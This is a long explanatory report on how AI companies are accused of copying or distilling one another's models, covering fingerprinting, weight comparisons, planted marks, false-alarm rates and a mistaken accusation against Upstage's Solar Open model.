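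Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An innocent company that has nearly caught up with the leaders is more likely than a weak competitor to be accused, and its model's errors also overlap more with those of the leaders' models.

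Models can make the same error because a wrong answer looks right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tests models on Colombian legal questions, reports that the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Other apparent errors come from a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions that 37 models had answered. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, and on six of those seven the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. An investigator could therefore count correct answers as shared errors.

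The averages do not explain every case. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, differing on about four of roughly 3,100. By comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently based on the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. Agreement that high is a good reason to ask the companies about it, but it is not proof of theft on its own, because the explanation could be a private licence or a mix-up in the leaderboard's data.

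### Similar answers to open questions

Open-ended questions may not give better evidence of theft, because different models often answer them similarly even though there is no correct answer to arrive at. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 such questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

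Someone who already suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models could take those phrases as confirmation. But DeepSeek-V3's answers were slightly closer to those of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family (0.82) than to GPT-4o's (0.81). Both OpenAI's models and the Qwen models that Alibaba sells access to also tended to resemble models from other companies. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear but could include shared data pipelines and contamination from AI-generated text.

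The percentages also make the answers sound more alike than they are. Answers to two unrelated questions score only about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look damning, but Jiang and colleagues offer such pairs only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried a harder comparison, using answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about what two answers to the same question score when they express different ideas.

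Some of the effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues drew pairs of answers from a single model, using a setting meant to make answers more varied, and 61% of the pairs scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Whether people would repeat each other less is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

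The choice of question also strongly affects how similar two models look. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and wording such as "avoid clichés" made the answers more varied. An accuser who tries many prompts and publishes the most striking matches will have some to show for almost any two models.

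None of these studies gives an accuser a reliable false-alarm rate, because nobody knows which pairs of models are innocent. If AI companies generally distil one another's models, as Musk testified, the average resemblance between models already includes some of the distillation that the accuser wants to detect. An accuser who used that average as the baseline for innocent models would therefore miss real cases. Assuming no resemblance at all would lead to accusations against nearly everyone, because innocent models also have things in common.

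### Shared ingredients

A new developer rarely designs everything itself. It can use a published architecture (the number and arrangement of a model's layers), a published tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces that the model reads) and public datasets. Two models built this way can have the same file layout and many identical settings, so the second may look like a renamed copy of the first or the product of stolen code. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, a shared architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement on errors, although some of those models probably also shared weights. Even parts of the weights can look alike by accident. A mistaken accusation against the Korean model Solar Open relied on such a similarity in the normalisation weights, a small set of scaling factors.

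Developers also unintentionally train their models on text that other models wrote. People post chatbot conversations, publish AI-written articles and upload collections of model answers. A developer that gathers text from the web picks some of this up, and its model can learn another model's habits from it, including giving that model's name as its own. The model can then say that a competitor made it, which is one of the most quotable signs of distillation, even if its developer did not distill the competitor's model.

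Within hours of Anthropic launching Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, some users who asked it in Chinese what model it was were told it was Qwen. Gjorgjievski (2026) reviewed the competing explanations in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, a post on the blog of the coding-tool company Kilo. He thought the most likely explanation was that Qwen's descriptions of itself are widespread on the Chinese internet. A model trained on enough Chinese examples of an assistant answering this question with "Qwen" may give the same reply to a short question in Chinese.

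Some users may not have been talking to Claude at all. Resellers offer cheap access to expensive models, and a dishonest one could pass the questions to Qwen instead. This probably accounts for some of the reports, but one user who suspected it tried Anthropic's official service and said that Claude called itself Qwen there too. The answer also varied. One user got the correct name by asking in English, and others were told "DeepSeek" or "Claude".

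Gjorgjievski takes this inconsistency as a sign that Anthropic had not distilled Qwen, because he would expect a distilled model to make the same mistake every time. That argument seems weak, because models choose their words partly at random, so a habit learned through distillation could also show up only occasionally, or only in Chinese. The model's occasional claim to be DeepSeek is better evidence against distillation, since widespread contamination would explain both names. A company distilling a rival for its skill at coding or mathematics also has little reason to collect answers about the rival's name, and can delete any it finds. None of this rules out distillation, and Gjorgjievski acknowledges that the public does not know whether Anthropic trained on Qwen's outputs.

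A model giving the wrong name for itself is weaker evidence of theft if innocent models often do the same. Suppose one innocent model in ten will give a wrong name if people ask often enough and in enough languages. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 10, so a 5% suspicion of theft would rise to about 34% at most. That is a reason to investigate, but probably not to make a public charge.

### Models that pass through many hands

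Open-weight models lead to resemblance more directly, because developers can lawfully build on the weights themselves. NVIDIA, for example, made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. NVIDIA's documentation names the DeepSeek model. Developers also merge models, often by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions, so one model can have many parents.

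Traces of a closed model can spread the same way. A hobbyist might publish 100,000 answers from a closed model, a laboratory might train an open-weight model on them, and a startup might fine-tune that model. The startup's product may then repeat the closed model's characteristic phrases, although the startup never had an account with the closed model's developer. Someone in the chain may have broken the terms of service, but anyone who accused the startup would be accusing the wrong party.

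Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, tested how much of this ancestry can still be detected after a new company retrains and renames a model. They work at Cisco and at VAIL, a company that fingerprints models, so both employers have an interest in showing that their tools work. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron family because its documentation describes some models that started from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights, and some from weights NVIDIA trained itself.

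Cisco's tool compared the weights of 184 models, and VAIL's compared how 1,159 models responded to fixed pieces of text. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many Qwen models were among the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's.

| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
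|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

On average, both tools put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts, so the ancestry had left a trace. The second row matters more for a false accusation. The models that NVIDIA trained itself were closer to Qwen than Qwen's share of the catalogue would suggest when compared by behaviour, but not when compared by weights. NVIDIA has disclosed using Qwen models to generate training text, which could explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out differences between the two tools and catalogues as the cause. It could also be luck, since the behavioural comparison included only ten such models.

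The two groups overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. Measured by behaviour, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models that started from Qwen weights and from 1% to 38% for those that NVIDIA trained itself. Measured by weights, both groups ranged from 7% to 33%. Anyone who tried to identify Qwen descendants from this share alone would have accused some models with no documented Qwen weights and missed some that have them. A direct comparison with one suspected parent could do better, because the share only describes the models most similar to a given model.

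Chang and colleagues list many innocent causes of similar behaviour, including shared tokenizers, common data and "convergence induced by benchmarks". They don't accept similar weights as sufficient proof that one model came from another. To establish descent, they require documentation naming the parent, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative analysis by a third party.

### What fast catching-up proves

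A laboratory can also attract suspicion by improving quickly. In July 2026, the broadcaster NDTV reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

A gap of a few months fits distillation better than weight theft. Distillation takes time because a developer has to collect the outputs and then train on them, while a thief with the weights could match the original almost immediately, unless it waited or spent time disguising the copy. But lawful advantages also let followers move faster than leaders. They can read about methods that others paid to discover, start from another company's open weights, and skip approaches that have already failed. They also save a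 lot of money by knowing from the start that something can be done.

A short lag is therefore weak evidence against any one laboratory. If most leading open-weight developers catch up in about five months, an innocent one should too, though the lag would look the same if all of them were distilling. A laboratory that caught up much faster than others with similar staff and computing power would give more reason for suspicion.

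Dates can be more useful than the length of the gap, because nobody can distil a model before it exists. When Kratsios alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, a pseudonymous commentator objected that K3 was already under internal evaluation by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough to distil. If those dates are right, they count against Fable 5 having a role in K3's early training, but they don't rule out a role in later rounds. Neither the commentator's word nor Kratsios's statement that the government has "information" is enough to settle the dispute, but Moonshot could support the objection with dated training records.

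### What innocent resemblance cannot explain

Convergence does not produce near-identical weights, because a large model starts training from billions of random numbers. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained models with the same architecture can settle into the same region of possible weights, but when the starting points differ, the match appears only after someone reorders the models' internal units. If two models' weights agree closely in their original order across most of the model, the two almost certainly have a common ancestor. That ancestor may be an open-weight model that both developers downloaded, and the match doesn't show which of the two came first. If one developer never released its weights and both deny using a common parent, few explanations remain besides unauthorised copying or an undisclosed agreement.

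Planted markers are also hard to reproduce by accident. A developer can train its model to give a nonsensical reply to a secret question, or work an arbitrary pattern into its outputs, and a rival model is unlikely to learn either from ordinary text. The rival model could still learn the marker from outputs that somebody else had published, as in the startup example. A match therefore shows that marked outputs reached the rival's training data, but not who took them from the developer.

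Records of mass querying don't depend on how closely two models resemble each other, and contaminated web text can't explain thousands of accounts opened under false names. Heavy use can still be innocent, since resellers, researchers and large customers all send millions of prompts. The person behind an account also may not work for the suspected company. But coincidence becomes very hard to believe if the payments and network addresses lead back to one laboratory and the prompts methodically cover the skills that its next model turns out to have. Even then, the logs only show what the laboratory collected, and proving that it used that material would require its training records.

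## What tests of model origin measure and how often they err

An accuser who can't see the suspect's training records can still test the suspect model. A provenance test looks for something that a derived model would probably keep from its parent and an independent model would probably lack. There are four main kinds:

| Test | What the examiner needs | What comes out | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
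| Comparing weights | The suspect's weights or internal activity | A similarity score, or the odds of a coincidence | The two models share an ancestor |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Permission to send prompts and read answers | The share of prompts that get a telltale answer | The suspect descends from the accuser's model or a close relative |
| Planted mark | The same, plus a mark added before the theft | The number of marked answers | The suspect inherited the accuser's weights or learned from its outputs |
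| Training-data test | Usually the suspect's confidence in each possible answer | A p-value | The suspect learned from the accuser's data |

All four produce a number, and somebody has to decide how high or low it must be before it counts against the suspect.

### Comparing weights

An examiner who has both models' weights can calculate how likely a match is to be a coincidence. Training starts from random numbers, so if two models are unrelated, the 17th of the thousands of units in a layer of one is no more likely to resemble the 17th unit in the other's matching layer than the 4,000th.

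In a statistical independence test, the examiner measures how well the two models' units match in their original order, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again, 999 times. If the models are unrelated, the original order is equivalent to one more random shuffle, so the chance that it matches better than all the others is one in 1,000. This false-alarm rate follows from how training works, so the examiner doesn't need a collection of unrelated models to estimate it. Shuffling also guards against relying on numbers that look alike in most models, which was the mistake in the Solar Open case.

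A thief can defeat the simple version by reordering the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. The examiner then has to match the units before comparing them, and the simple calculation no longer applies. Other methods of this kind include HuRef, which turns stable features of the weights into a readable signature, and REEF, which compares how two models represent the same inputs internally.

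### Asking questions through an interface

Most accusers can test a suspect model only by sending it prompts and reading its answers. Ordinary questions reveal little about a model's origin because unrelated models give many of the same answers, including wrong ones. Wu, Bai and colleagues therefore construct questions that bring out a peculiarity of one model (*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, 2026).

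One test of model origin starts with a multiple-choice question. The examiner records the protected model's answer and picks another option to which the model assigns a very low probability. A search program then tries strings of text in front of the question, replacing pieces until the model switches to the unlikely option. The string may look like gibberish, but it works because of details of that model's weights, and models derived from it tend to react the same way. The examiner sends 20 such prompts to the suspect model and counts how often it picks the unlikely option.

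In one comparison, a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family picked the planned option every time. Models derived from it did so 68% of the time on average, and independent models 10%. The gap was narrower for Meta's Llama 3, which picked the planned option 65% of the time, compared with 45% for derived models and 29% for independent ones. Across four protected models, the average AUC was 0.986. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1.

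An AUC measures how well a test ranks models, but not how many innocent models a particular threshold would wrongly flag or whether that threshold will still work when conditions change. When Wu and colleagues queried a protected Llama 3 model through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, it picked the planned option only 29% of the time. Three independent models did so between 0% and 12% of the time. The ranking was still perfect, but a threshold of 40%, for example, would have missed the protected model.

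### Planting a mark before the theft

A developer can also train a habit into its model before release and look for it later. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, hide such a habit in how a model phrases its conclusions. Their main example uses school mathematics problems and four secret sentence structures. One structure produces sentences such as "The result comes to 42 after the values are added."

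To plant the mark, they have another language model write worked solutions whose last sentence uses one of the secret structures, and discard any that don't. They then fine-tune the model on 500 of these solutions mixed with 500 ordinary examples, which keep it from using the structures in other subjects. One marked model used a secret structure in 98 of 100 new mathematics answers and in none of 500 answers to questions from five other test sets.

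To test a suspect, the examiner sends it 100 new mathematics problems and takes the last sentence of each answer. An automated judge decides whether the sentence has one of the secret structures, and an uncertain judgement counts as a no. People and other models also write sentences like these, so the examiner needs to know how many marked answers are too many for an innocent model.

### Setting the threshold at 22

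Sun and colleagues wanted at most a one in 1,000 chance of accusing an innocent model. They first gave 100 problems to each of three unmarked models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. The judge found no marked answers.

Zero in 100 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an innocent model produced a marked answer 1% of the time, it would still produce none in 100 tries about 37% of the time. So they asked how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising, and drew the line at 5%:

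(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 2.95%.

They used this upper bound in place of the observed zero. They did not pool the three models' results into zero in 300, which would have lowered the bound to about 1%, because pooling assumes that all three models have the same rate.

At 2.95%, an innocent model would give about three marked answers in 100 on average. It could give more by bad luck, so they added a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a count is likely to stray from its average. For 100 answers and a one-in-1,000 risk, the margin is

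√(100/2 × ln 1,000) = 18.58.

The sum of 2.95 and 18.58 is 21.53, which the paper rounds up to 22. Its main text requires more than 22 marked answers and its appendix requires at least 22, so the two rules differ only for a suspect that scores exactly 22. Under the appendix's rule, the formula gives a false alarm chance of at most about 0.07%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for many kinds of data, so it gives a higher threshold than necessary. An exact calculation from the same assumptions would set the threshold at 10. The marked models usually scored above 90, so the higher threshold reduced detection only slightly in these experiments, and it leaves some room for error in the 2.95%.

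### What three innocent models can prove

The risk of a false accusation depends on whether the suspect resembles the three reference models. Suppose an innocent company trained its model on many tutoring materials that often end with "the result comes to", and the model now ends 20% of its answers that way. It would reach 22 marked answers in about 35% of tests. If it ended 15% of its answers that way, it would reach 22 in about 4% of tests, which is still roughly forty times the promised rate. In both cases the formula would be correct, but its input would be wrong for this suspect.

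The reference models were also small, with at most about 7 billion weights, and two of the three came from the same family. A suspect in a real dispute would more likely be a much larger model, trained later on web text that could include the accuser's marked answers. Nobody can measure the effect of such text with models released before the mark existed.

Asking these models more questions doesn't solve this. Three hundred answers show fairly precisely how three models behave, but the accuser needs to know how often innocent models in general have the habit, and only three were tested. Applying the same 5% reasoning to whole models, zero false alarms among three is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%. The true rate is probably far lower, since the secret structures are fairly specific, but this experiment can't establish that.

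| Innocent models tested, with no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Wu and colleagues face the same difficulty. They got a perfect AUC for three of their four protected models, but compared each of those with only eight or nine independent models. A perfect AUC also shows only that some threshold separates derived models from independent ones, and that threshold is easy to find after seeing the scores. They recommend fixing the threshold beforehand and, where possible, calibrating it on a separate set of models known to be independent.

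All these figures assume that the innocent models are a fair sample of the models an accuser might suspect. Fifty-nine fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model wouldn't count as 59 independent models, because they would probably share whatever behavior triggers the test.

### Mistaking similar data for stolen data

Training-data tests can err when they use the wrong baseline for an innocent model. Dataset inference, an early test of this kind for image classifiers, relies on a model's answers usually being harder to change for examples it trained on. The examiner takes images from the accuser's private training set and from public sources, and measures how much each one must change before the accuser's model gives a different answer. The examiner uses these measurements to train a small program to tell the two groups apart, then takes the same measurements on the suspect model. If the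 program rates the private images as more like training data than the public ones, the test classifies the suspect as stolen.

In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for theft in models they knew to be innocent. They randomly split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, into two halves. They fine-tuned one model on each half, and a third on the first half with visual noise added. They then tested whether each model had been stolen from a model trained on the other half.

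The test flagged all three innocent models as stolen, with p-values of 10⁻⁴⁸, 10⁻²⁸ and 10⁻²¹. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were nothing to detect, and Zhu and colleagues count any value below 0.01 as a detection. An accuser who reported a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁸ would seem to have conclusive evidence.

Those p-values rule out luck as the explanation. The suspect did respond differently to the private images, but probably because it had learned from very similar ones. The test's null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that a small p-value rejects, was that the suspect would treat private and public images alike. A competitor's model built for the same task could easily treat them differently even if nothing had been stolen. Testing more images would have made the p-value even smaller without adding evidence of theft.

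Zhu and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses in this test because they were introducing a competing one, and they used small image classifiers rather than language models. The problem still applies to language models, though, because their developers also train on overlapping data. To fix it, Zhu and colleagues propose training two more models for comparison, so that the examiner can subtract what any model would learn from similar data and test for what remains.

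### Evidence prepared by a dishonest accuser

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how a dishonest accuser could prepare a test that innocent models are bound to fail. In the procedure the paper studied, an accuser registers its model and its test questions with a trusted timestamp. If a dispute arises, a judge puts the registered questions to the suspect model and counts the matching answers. The timestamp is supposed to stop the accuser from inventing questions to fit the suspect.

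A dishonest accuser can prepare false evidence against a model without seeing it. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and other classifiers often give the changed image the same wrong label. The accuser can search for images that many models mislabel alike and register them before a competitor releases a model for the same task. The judge then finds that the competitor's model makes the registered mistakes and that the accuser's registration came first.

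Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for resolving disputes over model ownership and tested false claims against several well-known ones. In realistic conditions, the false claims succeeded against every scheme they tried and every model they targeted, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition image-recognition service. To make such a claim, an accuser needs only training data similar to the accused competitor's.

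The judge's threshold affects how easily a false claim succeeds. A judge can train some independent models and set the threshold at the highest score any of them gets, which makes thieves easy to catch but leaves little protection against false claims. Setting it at the lowest score among known copies makes false claims harder but lets a thief escape by altering the model a little more. Liu and colleagues consider an average of the two groups' scores the most sensible choice in practice. That gives both errors some weight but ignores which one does more harm.

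*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to tests that compare models' outputs in general rather than their mistakes. The dishonest accuser makes images unusually easy, so that every competent model gives the same confident answer. In a trial of the ModelDiff test on dog photographs, the attack cut the average distance between the accuser's model and innocent ones from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so after the attack innocent models measured closer to the accuser's model, on average, than real copies did.

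Their remedy is to make the accuser commit to a specific pattern as well as to the questions. For example, the accuser registers a logo made of 256 black or white squares and adjusts the test images until its model's outputs reproduce the logo. The judge then counts how many squares the suspect model gets wrong. A model that produced each square at random would get about 128 wrong, and its chance of getting 80 or fewer wrong is below one in a billion, so the judge treats 80 or fewer as a match.

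That figure assumes that an innocent model's outputs behave like coin flips, which may not be true, especially if a dishonest accuser chose the images. Shao and colleagues therefore let the attacker optimise the images against several independent models, and found that the innocent models' error rates hardly changed. This is decent evidence that the remedy works, though a cleverer attack might be more effective.

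Most of this work used image classifiers. Language models may have a similar weakness, since Wu and colleagues found that when they made their text strings very strong, unrelated models also began to give the planned answer. They stop the search early to avoid this, but a dishonest accuser would continue it.

### What the tests miss

A thief is unlikely to deploy a stolen model unchanged. Shao and colleagues compared their method with older ones on image models they had altered in several ways and on models not derived from the original. In their table, an extracted copy is a model trained on the original's answers, as in distillation. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result for alleged theft by extraction.

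| Method | False alarms | Fine-tuned copies detected | Extracted copies detected | Likelihood ratio for extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 30.6% | 100% | 50% | 1.6 |
| SAC | 39.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Zest | 7.6% | 100% | 25% | 3.3 |
| ModelDiff | 4.0% | 100% | 50% | 12.5 |
| MetaV | 4.8% | 100% | 87.5% | 18 |
| FIT-Print | 0% | 100% | 100% | No finite estimate |

Every method caught all the fine-tuned copies, so the methods differ mainly in their false alarms and in how well they detect extracted copies. SAC caught every extracted copy but also flagged two in five innocent models, so a positive result from it is weak evidence of copying. Only eight extracted copies were tested, so the detection rates for extraction are rough. The false-alarm rates come from 144 checks, but the models checked all descended from four originals, so FIT-Print's rate of zero is weaker evidence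 than 144 independent checks would provide.

Error rates also depend heavily on how the experiment is set up. MetaV did well in that table, but *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) built it from only one protected model and one independent model, because training many models takes a lot of computation. Its AUC for distilled image classifiers was then 0.60, not much better than guessing. An accuser therefore can't assume that a published error rate applies to a version of the test built with less computation.

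Yang and colleagues' own method held up better, but distillation still weakened it on some tasks. They tested it on 100 independent models and 91 pirated ones for each of five tasks. For image classification, its AUC was 0.996 for fine-tuned copies and 0.79 for distilled ones. For predicting protein properties, the figures were 1.00 and 0.53, the latter close to chance. On two other tasks, it recognised distilled copies almost perfectly. A test that finds fine-tuned copies may therefore miss distilled ones, and a result for one kind of model may not apply to another.

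Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 answers from a Mistral model. This raised the Llama model's agreement with Mistral from 49% to 68%, and its AUC on their test from 0.31 to 0.88. They used eight independent models for the Mistral comparison, and a single trained model that outscored seven of them would get an AUC of 0.88. Any threshold low enough to catch the trained model would then also flag the eighth independent model.

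Planted marks can do better against distillation if the distiller asks about the right subject. Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a marked model. When 50 of those answers were to mathematics problems, 57 of the student's 100 test answers carried the mark, far above the threshold of 22. When none were, the test did not detect the mark. The five older planted-mark methods they tried failed at every proportion of mathematics problems, and fine-tuning the marked model on Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, also defeated four of them.

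A test sensitive enough to detect distillation can also flag a developer who only trained on published copies of the marked answers. Sun and colleagues assume that the thief doesn't know the secret structures. A thief who worked them out could filter or rewrite the marked sentences, a problem Sun and colleagues leave to future research.

A model sometimes fails to learn the mark meant to identify it. MOVE, a method for image classifiers, repaints a tenth of the training pictures in a chosen artistic style and later checks whether a suspect model has learned to handle that style. Zhu and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning a pretrained classifier, which is how many companies build models. The resulting model labelled only 17.5% of the repainted pictures correctly, and the test gave an exact copy of it a p-value of 0.55, which is no evidence of theft. A developer can discover this failure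 by testing its own model before release, but cannot fix it after a theft.

### Models nobody can question

Because of the risk of false alarms, Yang and colleagues describe fingerprinting as "an initial screening tool that produces preliminary evidence", and suggest following a positive result with more questions, other kinds of evidence and, if necessary, a third party's ruling. This caution seems right for every test described here except perhaps a full comparison of weights, where a close match can practically rule out coincidence, though it doesn't show who copied whom.

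Their advice assumes that the examiner can send the suspect model more prompts. Anyone with an account can do that with a commercial model, although the provider might recognise odd prompts and block them. An examiner who runs an open-weight model locally does not face this problem.

A government that stole a model for its intelligence service or army would probably not release the weights or offer an interface. The accusing state could then run neither the test that shuffles weights nor the one that sends a model 100 mathematics problems. It might find a planted mark in leaked documents, but Sun and colleagues' rule requires answers to questions in one chosen subject, and a handful of leaked memos would be unlikely to supply them. It could also test the products of companies that it suspects of receiving the weights. A convincing match would be evidence that a company has the model, but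 not that the government took it, and a negative result would be little evidence about what the government runs in secret.

The accused state has a similar problem. It could clear itself by letting an examiner compare the weights, but that would reveal a secret model. Even an innocent state has good reason to refuse, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Unless the two states have agreed beforehand on some form of access, a charge about a secret model has to rest on intrusion traces, informants or intercepted messages, for which nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

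## Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air: a mistaken accusation step by step

In January 2026, the head of one South Korean AI company accused another of copying a Chinese model, and apologised two days later. Anyone could download and examine the suspect model, unlike a government's secret model. The accuser had measured a real similarity between the two models, but the same measurement would have found much the same similarity between unrelated models.

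### The charge

The South Korean government was funding Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage to build domestic large language models, and planned to eliminate one of the five teams after an evaluation in January. Each team had to train its model from scratch, so a model that started from someone else's trained weights would not qualify. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry would judge this by technical evidence such as random starting weights and a complete training record.

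Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed Upstage had made the model by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He pointed to a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

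Upstage could have downloaded GLM-4.5-Air lawfully, so it was accused of misleading the government, not of stealing from Zhipu. A mistaken accusation could still have removed Upstage from the programme and hurt its plans to list its shares. Missing a real violation would also have done harm, because the government would have spent public money on a relabelled Chinese model while an honest team risked elimination.

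Ko later said he went public before checking further because people were discussing the model at a national level. That was also a reason to be more careful, since a mistaken accusation does more damage when more people hear it. The evaluation was due to run from 5 to 15 January, so he could have asked Upstage or the ministry privately and still had time to object before the government eliminated anyone.

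### Upstage opens its records

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next afternoon at a meeting in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reported that about 2,000 people were watching the live stream at once. Kim showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In the logs, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, started high and gradually fell over three months, while its scores on a standard multiple-choice test rose.

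That is what training from a random start should look like. A model that gives equal probability to each of the 196,000 pieces of text in Solar Open's vocabulary has a loss of ln 196,000, or about 12.2. A copy of a finished model would normally start much lower. But a developer that kept GLM's inner layers and gave them a new vocabulary might also see a high loss at first. An examiner can rule this out by using early checkpoints to see whether the inner layers also started from random numbers.

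An early checkpoint can also help link the finished model to its starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that even an untrained language model predicts some pieces of text more often than others, and that its random starting weights determine which ones. When given 10,000 random sequences, an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same piece of text about 10% of the time. The same model with different starting weights favoured a different piece. Traces of these biases survive training, so an examiner could look for them in both a developer's first checkpoint and its finished model.

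By then, Ko had deleted his original report and changed his accusation. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quoted a later post in which he said that another group of weights also had nearly the same distribution in both models. He conceded that similar structures and training code would naturally produce this similarity, but now claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without crediting it.

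Kim answered that major open-source developers don't publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. He said that Upstage's code for running the finished model did include parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that the company had updated its licence notice to cite the source accurately. The complaint about attribution may have had some merit, but it did not support the charge about the weights.

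Kim also denied that Upstage had reused another model's tokenizer. The two vocabularies shared about 80,000 entries, which he said was 41% of Solar Open's 196,000. The shared entries make up 53% of the other model's roughly 150,000, which supports his denial less strongly but is still below the 70% or more that he said was usual for related tokenizers. Even a copied tokenizer would not have shown that Upstage copied the weights.

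### The withdrawal

Ko apologised on 3 January to Kim, others involved and people in the industry. In the apology quoted by Asia Business Daily, he said he was sorry for making the allegations so suddenly, but did not say outright that Upstage had trained its model independently. The accusation still counts as mistaken, because he had taken down the report and the measurement behind it could not distinguish a copy from an independent model.

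The science minister, Baek Kyung-hoon, thanked both chief executives and said the debate had shown him a bright future for Korean AI. His ministry had said it would run additional checks on Solar Open, but the two companies settled the dispute before the official evaluation began. Upstage kept developing the model, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Solar Open 1 as the previous generation.

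### How unrelated weights can be 96.8% similar

Each layer of a large language model rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size, then multiplies each by a learned factor called a normalisation weight. Those Ko compared make up about 0.0004% of Solar Open, or roughly 400,000 of its 100 billion weights. Most weights start as random positive or negative numbers, but normalisation weights usually start at 1, and nearly all remain positive after training.

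Ko measured cosine similarity, which works badly on lists of positive numbers. Suppose three models have only three normalisation weights each:

- Model A: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1
- Model B, unrelated to A: 1.1, 0.8, 1.1
- Model C, made by fine-tuning A: 0.9, 1.0, 1.2

To get the cosine similarity of A and B, multiply the lists entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

(0.9 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 0.8 + 1.1 × 1.1) / (√3.02 × √3.06) = 3.00 / 3.04 = 0.987.

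The two models look almost identical because every number is close to 1. Subtracting each list's mean before comparing them removes this effect. A becomes −0.1, 0, 0.1 and B becomes 0.1, −0.2, 0.1. The products are now −0.01, 0 and 0.01, which add up to zero. This version of the calculation is the Pearson correlation.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting means |
|---|---|---|
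| A and B (unrelated) | 0.987 | 0.00 |
| A and C (derived) | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The same thing happens with longer lists. If two unrelated lists have the same mean, and each has a standard deviation equal to a fraction *s* of that mean, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + *s*²). A spread of 10% gives 0.99, and 18% gives 0.968, the figure Ko published.

The cosine similarity between the normalisation weights of Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air is about 0.95 to 0.99, but unrelated models also score about 0.99. Subtracting the means leaves a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar Open and GLM, compared with about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly built from GLM.

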